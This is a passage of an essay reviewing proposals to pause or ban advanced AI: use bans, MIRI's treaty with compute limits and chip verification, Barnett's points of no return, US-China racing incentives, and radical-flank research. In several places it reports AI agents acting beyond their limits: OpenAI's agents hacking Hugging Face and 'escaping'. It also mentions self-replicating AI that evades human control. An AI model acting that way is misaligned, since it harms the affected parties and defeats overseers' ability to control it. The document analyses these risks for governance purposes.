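Supporters of narrower bans want to keep the benefits of AI but forbid uses such as mass surveillance or killing without human control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reviews work by some arms control scholars who would restrict only well-defined military capabilities, and only where rival countries want limits and can verify them.

The 1963 nuclear test ban is a good precedent because other countries could detect the tests it covered. Pittsburgh's facial recognition ban is a warning because police could keep using the state's software. A use ban works best if outsiders can tell a forbidden use from a permitted one, which is difficult when the same model can be used for both.

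For a ban on uses to work, the danger must also come from what people choose to do with AI. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had chosen to use them that way. A ban on uses would do little about accidents like this, so people who mainly fear losing control of AI usually want limits on building it.

### A conditional pause or a permanent ban

*An International Agreement* is the most detailed proposal for a conditional pause. It was written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a worldwide halt. The paper suggests lifting the restrictions after years of successful alignment research, once experts agree that the methods work for superintelligence and governments can prevent misuse. This could take decades. It says a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

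The Berg letter shows that scientists can stop, agree on safeguards and start again within a year. But biologists could reduce the danger by using weakened bacteria, whereas evidence about the safety of superintelligence would have to come from weaker systems that may behave differently. A pause also needs someone to judge honestly when the conditions have been met. Texas, for example, resumed reviewing data centre permits before publishing the findings of its own study.

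A permanent ban like the one Sanders and Casar propose avoids that judgement, because no company could earn permission by passing a test. Austria's ban on nuclear power has held, but the Belgian reversal and the landmine withdrawals suggest that permanent bans often last only until the next emergency. For a permanent ban to succeed, officials would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone finished building it. People would also have to stay willing to give up any benefits it might offer, including cures for diseases they have.

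### Working with the companies

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains why he was leaving a grant-making foundation to help design Claude's character. He thinks AI companies are unusually well placed to share credible evidence of danger, set good examples for testing, and support regulation. He expects Anthropic to do more good this way than harm by speeding up the AI race, though he is less sure than he would like to be.

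Carlsmith joined Anthropic despite serious concerns about the risks of its work. Readers of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* on the forum LessWrong quote his view that companies like Anthropic are building something with a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. He also thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He supports the right kind of global prohibition, but he hadn't signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence because he was unsure how much public support a safe technology should need.

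Meselson's campaign against biological weapons is the best historical support for working inside AI companies, since he advised officials and organised protests at the same time. But he did not work at Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological weapons laboratory, or have a financial stake in it. A reader objected that if Carlsmith held Anthropic shares, he could lose a fortune by advising the company to stop. Carlsmith conceded that the conflict of interest was real but decided to accept the shares for now.

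Insiders therefore need enough power to win an argument when safety is expensive. Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, said in an interview quoted in the same discussion that he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases he would first ask what a pause could accomplish, since it might persuade governments and rivals to act, or they might laugh and continue. *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, from the careers advice group 80,000 Hours, concludes that "it's complicated", because some of these jobs may be the most useful a person could do and others may be extremely harmful.

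### Giving up something this useful

The value of AI is the strongest historical argument against an outright ban. Nixon's staff could find no clear military use for lethal biological weapons, while AI is useful to armies, hospitals and schoolchildren. Germany did close valuable reactors, but Germans could still buy electricity from other sources.

MIRI's proposed treaty is meant to offer a similar substitute by letting people keep the AI they already have. It would also permit new systems for specific jobs, such as driving cars. People would give up future improvements, which are easier to forgo than a tool they use every day. MIRI still lists serious costs, including lost benefits, harm to industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead.

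Those costs are likely to rise. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) points out that investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that AI will keep improving, and that AI companies' political influence will probably grow. But job losses or a serious accident could turn public opinion against the companies.

### Checking a ban by counting chips

MIRI's proposed treaty would limit the computing used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. The upper limit is strict, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times as much.

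To enforce these limits, governments would move AI chips into monitored data centres. Outside these centres, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The table shows why the cluster limit is so low, assuming each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's maximum in a common low-precision format.

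| H100 chips | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About a week | About two years |
| 100 | About a day | About four months |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | About a day |

Inspectors could check what the chips were doing by installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and rerunning part of a declared job to see whether it gave the same result. If they still had doubts, they could have the chips switched off. Unlike biological weapons inspectors, they wouldn't have to prove why somebody started an illegal training run. But the amount of computing is only a stand-in for danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that regulators would ideally ban dangerous AI directly, but people understand the dangers too poorly to do so.

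In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals of this kind and ask where enforcement would fail first. They think governments could track new chips, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the memory, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-making machines. Monitoring known data centres also looks feasible.

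The treaty's weak point is finding hidden chips. Public research had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it covered only large sites. Governments could find many more with sales records and informants. Satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A site with 100 chips could look like an ordinary building and break the treaty's upper limit in four months.

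One such site would not produce superintelligence today, since training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. But better training methods cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, according to estimates Barnett cites. At the slowest of these rates, a job that needs 10,000 chips now would need about 14 in six years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research on such methods, and governments would interview researchers and protect whistleblowers to check for violations.

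The treaty proposal acknowledges that these measures could help a repressive government, but argues that the present course is worse because control of superintelligence could end up with ten people or fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten work for the Existential Risk Observatory, so most of this evidence comes from groups that worry about AI catastrophe. These groups have reason to hope that verification is possible, so their doubts about finding hidden chips are more convincing.

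### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Many of these plans treat chips like uranium, which inspectors already track. *The Nuclear Analogy* covers 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and some explain where the comparison fails. Chips are not radioactive, so they are harder to detect. More importantly, a country needs more uranium for each new bomb, but anyone who obtains a trained model can copy it. Controls on chips therefore do much less good after somebody has trained a dangerous model and lost control of the file.

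Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled the first nuclear programmes. AI also has thousands of peaceful uses, unlike nuclear weapons. And there has been no AI disaster like Hiroshima to convince governments that they face a shared danger. For these reasons, many of the scholars doubt that the world can simply copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has had trouble enforcing its own rules.

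The comparison with atomic energy is more useful for thinking about timing. Between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously discussed proposals for international control that would normally have looked naive. The escape of OpenAI's agents had a similar but weaker effect, making a slowdown respectable among people who had dismissed the idea. A government that waits for such a shock before acting needs to have the means of control ready when it comes.

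### The Closing Window

Barnett, who also helped write MIRI's treaty, argues that governments may lose those means before they decide to use them. He describes 15 ways this could happen and judges five almost impossible to reverse. Two are advances in knowledge: steadily better training methods and an entirely new approach to AI. The other three are training a catastrophically dangerous model, releasing one, and releasing AI that can survive and copy itself without human help.

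The key step is from training a model to using it, because use is much harder to monitor. Training a frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips, but a few are enough to run it. The files of the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. If a country trained a dangerous model and then promised to delete it, no other country could be sure that every copy was gone, so governments would have to monitor even small clusters of chips.

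Political changes such as companies' growing influence would be easier to reverse. Barnett places the spread of untracked chips in between, because governments could in principle find the chips again, though at great cost.

He admits that nobody knows where the point of no return lies, and concludes that governments should act early. That reasoning alone doesn't settle how early, since it would also have supported acting in 2015. It is more persuasive for the modest measures he recommends, such as recording where AI chips are, building location checks into new ones, and encouraging small customers to rent computing instead of buying chips. These would leave companies free to keep developing AI, so even critics who think a pause today would be a mistake might accept them as a precaution.

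Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help build a catastrophic successor. In September 2026, Amodei gave AI's growing role in building better AI as a reason to slow down, so this part of the window may already be closing.

### Would a pause hand the lead to a rival?

The case against one country stopping alone is strong. The treaty proposal estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. The United States gave up its biological weapons programme while the Soviet Union was building a larger one. A lead in AI could matter much more than a lead in biological weapons, and people who fear Chinese dominance don't want to depend on Chinese restraint.

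The reply is that both countries should stop together and check on each other. Whether that is in a country's interest depends on its chance of winning the race, *p*, and on the chance, *q*, that superintelligence causes a catastrophe whoever builds it. Suppose that, compared with a joint halt, winning is worth 10, losing costs 10 and a catastrophe costs 100. These numbers are invented, but they show how the argument works. The value of racing is then

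10(2*p* − 1)(1 − *q*) − 100*q*.

If the two countries are evenly matched, *p* is 50% and the first part disappears, so both do better by halting at any level of risk. A country that is 90% sure of winning would prefer to race if it thought the risk was below about 7%. If its rival stopped and it could continue in secret, it would be certain to win, and it would do better by cheating at any risk below about 9%. At a risk of 20%, it wouldn't want to build superintelligence even with no competition.

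Much of the argument about China is therefore about how dangerous superintelligence is. Trump's view that whoever wins superintelligence wins makes sense if *q* is tiny. If leaders on both sides believed the risk was high, they would have less reason to cheat, and verification could be looser. They currently disagree, so a treaty would need verification that can catch cheating.

Nuclear history suggests that the leading country will be the hardest to persuade and the country behind it the most suspicious. According to one work in *The Nuclear Analogy*, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan because it seemed designed to preserve the American advantage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers could destroy each other. Under MIRI's proposed treaty, the United States would give up its lead, which makes the treaty more attractive to China and harder for the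 United States to accept.

The inspections the treaty would need have some precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to intrusive checks of each other's nuclear sites under the START treaties, despite deep distrust. But an agreement between the United States and China would not be enough, because the next country would probably catch up within a couple of years, according to the proposal. Members would use export controls and sanctions against countries that refused to join, and would disrupt those countries' AI projects if these measures failed. This could mean military force, so the treaty carries a risk of war that a boycott or a company's own pause does not.

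Keeping a lead is also harder than advocates of racing assume. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. *The Nuclear Analogy* discusses a study by the philosopher Toby Ord, who concludes that rivals would stay close behind even an AI project with similar security, leaving the leader little time to make its system safe.

### Do radical groups hurt moderate ones?

Campaigners for a pause sometimes worry that people who demand more than a pause, or who break the law, will discredit them. That worry became concrete when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat from an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI, as Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports. Both Stop AI and another protest group, PauseAI, condemned violence.

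*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people that tested the effect of radical groups. Participants first read about one campaign group. The researchers varied the group's aims (moderate or radical) and its tactics (peaceful marches, or actions such as blocking traffic and throwing animal blood over meat lorries). Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group and rated their support for it.

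| Experiment | Support for the moderate group after reading about radical tactics | After reading about moderate tactics | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal rights | 5.25 | 5.01 | 0.14 |
| Climate | 73.15 | 69.31 | 0.14 |

The two experiments used different rating scales, but in both, radical tactics helped the moderates by the same small amount. The effect was 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. The tactics hurt the group that used them, and in the animal rights experiment its support fell from 3.94 to 2.99.

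*The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (Anthropocene Magazine, 2025) describes similar findings from studies of 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain. Extreme protests reduced support for the activists but did no detectable harm to the wider climate movement.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics affected support for the moderate group, but radical aims had no clear effect. The experiment therefore does not support the claim that the proposed permanent ban makes a temporary pause look reasonable. Simpson and colleagues also warn that reading about two groups in quick succession may exaggerate the contrast between them. They measured public sympathy, but AI campaigners also need to persuade officials, who may respond to a threat of violence by refusing to meet any campaigners.

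### Refusing whatever the results

Some people would refuse to build a technology even if they were certain somebody else would build it. Google's employees objected to taking part in war at all, whether it would go better or worse without Google.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case close to this one in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, an unemployed chemist, can take a job developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work. Williams thought that a theory on which George should simply accept leaves out his integrity, because his deepest commitments become one more item to add up. Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people who knowingly join in what a group does share responsibility for it, even if their own contribution makes no difference.

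The sociologist Ruha Benjamin considers refusal by the people a technology is used on. In *Informed Refusal* (2016), she argues that medical ethics pays much attention to informed consent and too little to the right to say no. In *Race After Technology* (2019), she argues that apparently neutral software can deepen racial inequality. She also thinks refusal can be constructive, because people who decline a system may expose whom it serves and make room for something better. Robert Williams did something similar when he sued in Detroit after his wrongful arrest.

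Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that George's clean conscience does not help the victims of his replacement's weapons. If careful researchers leave AI companies, less careful ones will train the models. Carlsmith takes the related view that he could be right to work at Anthropic even if the company did more harm than good overall, as long as his own contribution was good.

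The argument that refusing is pointless because someone else will do the work is weaker than it looks, because it depends on a prediction that the person making it often has a financial reason to believe. If everyone accepts that prediction, nobody refuses, even when enough refusals would have stopped the work. But consequentialists are right that people who refuse can't assume they have prevented the harm.

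The moral argument for refusal is most convincing when refusers bear the consequences themselves, as an engineer does when she gives up a salary by turning down a job at an AI company. Zambia's government refused food on behalf of hungry people, and a government that banned advanced AI would likewise be deciding for patients who might have benefited from it. Advocates of a ban therefore need to show that the danger is large enough and that the ban would reduce it, rather than rely on their own wish to avoid complicity.
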